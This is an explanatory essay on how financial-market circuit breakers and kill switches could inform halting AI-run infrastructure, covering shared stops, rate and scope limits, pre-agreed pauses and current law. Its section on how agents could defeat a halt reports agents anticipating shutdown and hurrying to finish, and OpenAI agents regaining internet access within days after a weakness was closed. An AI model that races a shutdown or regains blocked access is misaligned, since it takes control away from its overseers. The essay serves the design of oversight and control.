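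Some members of the Bank's panel doubted that AI posed new risks compared with older trading algorithms. Others replied that AI systems can respond differently to the same input and operate on a larger scale. Because their responses can vary, a firm can't assume that a model that behaved well in one drill will behave the same way in the next.

### Safety devices as a source of accidents

Perrow's theory predicts that a stop function will create new dangers. The function needs something to detect the fault, a rule for deciding when to act and a connection to every machine it controls. Each of these can fail, or an attacker can misuse it. Cloudflare's kill switch caused an outage in 2025 because engineers applied it to a type of rule they had never used it on.

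A shared stop also connects systems that were previously independent. Suppose ten regional grids each have their own stop, and each stop trips by mistake once in ten years. On average, one region a year loses its controller, and the other nine can help. If all ten share a single stop with the same error rate, the average is still one regional failure a year, but all ten regions fail at once every ten years. A shared stop can halt more systems in a real emergency, which also makes a false alarm more harmful.

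In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (2022), the sociologists Min and Borch applied Perrow's ideas to trading firms. They drew on interviews and observation inside a firm, and concluded that automated markets are both complex and tightly coupled, the two conditions in Perrow's theory. They also found that firms can reduce their own risks by borrowing practices from organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. But caution at individual firms can make the whole market less stable, as it did in 2010.

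Interviews cannot show how often this happens, but the argument also applies to infrastructure. If every cloud company's agents stop accepting work when they detect trouble, each company protects itself, but customers cannot move their work elsewhere. Individual kill switches therefore need some coordination, which brings back the complexity that worried Perrow. Keeping systems apart, as in his air traffic control example, may avoid that problem, because separation works all the time and does not depend on detecting an emergency.

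### The case for limits set in advance

The best case for borrowing from markets relies on limits set before a fault begins. Exchanges have price bands, staged auctions and published thresholds. The equivalents for AI-run infrastructure would be limits on how fast a system can act and what it can access, staged releases of changes, and pauses on terms that competitors agree to in advance.

Suppose a cloud company lets its agents change at most 1 percent of its servers every ten minutes. Operators who reported detection times for failures of ordinary automation noticed the fault within 2 to 17 minutes. After 17 minutes, a faulty change would have reached 2 percent of the servers, and the company could stop it there. With no limit, the change could reach all of them within seconds, as a policy update did at Google in June 2025.

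The limit slows the spread of a fault, which gives people time to recover, as slicing Citigroup's mistaken order did in 2022. It works without anyone having to find the cause or design a perfect alarm. It also slows good changes, which take more than 16 hours to reach every server. A company would need an exception for urgent security updates, but people can easily use a faster route for changes that aren't urgent, as the Cloudflare outage shows.

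Limits on scope contain an agent's mistakes even if nobody notices them for weeks. For example, an agent might be allowed to spend no more than $1,000 and open only one database. However, a company with 1,000 such agents could lose $1 million if they all made the same mistake, so it also needs a limit on the whole fleet. Nasdaq's kill switch has the same weakness when a firm sets a separate limit for each of its trading codes.

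Companies are more likely to accept a pause if an agreement requires their rivals to stop too. Agreeing in advance also lets them decide, while nothing is wrong, who can call the pause, which services must continue and who restarts first. The stock exchanges had no common plan for the morning after a full-day halt until 2020. Some members of the Bank of England's panel also favoured "predefined circuit breakers" for the riskiest uses of AI.

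### How agents could defeat a halt

Danielsson warns that AI may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. An agent that has to finish a task might hurry when it expects a pause, as traders do when the magnet effect pulls prices towards a trigger. A constant speed limit gives it less reason to hurry because there is no threshold to act before. Operators can also keep the controls out of the agent's reach, but this is difficult. OpenAI closed a known weakness in July 2026, and within days its agents had regained internet access.

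Punishment does not help much either. Danielsson notes that an AI system does not fear prison or the loss of a bonus. The company that runs it can still be fined, which gives its managers a reason to install and test controls, but a fine cannot make an agent more cautious halfway through a task.

Work can also move to a system that has not stopped. When S&P 500 futures reached their overnight limit in March 2020, some investors sold the fund SPY instead. Many programs that use AI models could switch providers in a similar way. Suppose two providers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 70. If the first halts and all its customers switch, the second receives 140 requests a second and fails too. An agreement could cover both providers or limit how quickly customers may switch, though such a limit would leave some customers without service.

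If a provider has only broken down, its customers should switch to another, and spare capacity elsewhere makes the halt safer. But moving an agent that is misusing its access only restarts the harm at the new provider. Whoever orders a halt therefore has to decide which work should continue, a choice exchanges don't face because they stop all trades alike.

The hardest problem is a fault that produces no signal. The limit of 1 percent of servers every ten minutes would not have contained a fault that went unnoticed for eight days, as the activity of OpenAI's agents did, because a faulty change would have reached every server in less than 17 hours. An operator could instead schedule pauses, for example after every 500 actions, and have somebody review the work before the agent continues. This would help only if the reviewer recognised the problem, and OpenAI's staff missed the significance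 of what they saw in May.

Companies can sometimes construct a signal for when to halt an agent. Knight could have compared its router's outgoing orders with the incoming ones, and an operator could similarly compare the files an agent opens with those its task requires. This is easy for a narrow task like issuing refunds and much harder for an open-ended one like researching medical spending. Limits on an agent's scope need no signal, so they protect better in open-ended work, although they also restrict what the agent can usefully do.

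### What the law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains the clearest legal requirement for a stop function. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement has not yet taken effect.

The article does not set a time limit for stopping the system, define a safe state for a power grid, or specify what an operator must check before restarting. It treats each AI system separately and makes no provision for halting several companies at once. It also covers only some infrastructure. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that acts as a safety component in electricity supply, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, but not models that plan warehouse stock or trade shares. The EU's 2017 trading rules separately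 require firms to be able to cancel their orders.

California's SB 1047, a stronger rule that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, the risk Danielsson raises. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, instead requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require a shutdown capability.

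The IMF notes that most existing financial-market rules apply to AI because they do not depend on the technology a firm uses. A US broker whose AI trades on an exchange must therefore still block orders above its preset limits. None of these rules provides a way to stop a model that many firms share. Breeden's market-wide guardrails might do so for trading, but in June 2026 she presented them only as an idea to explore.
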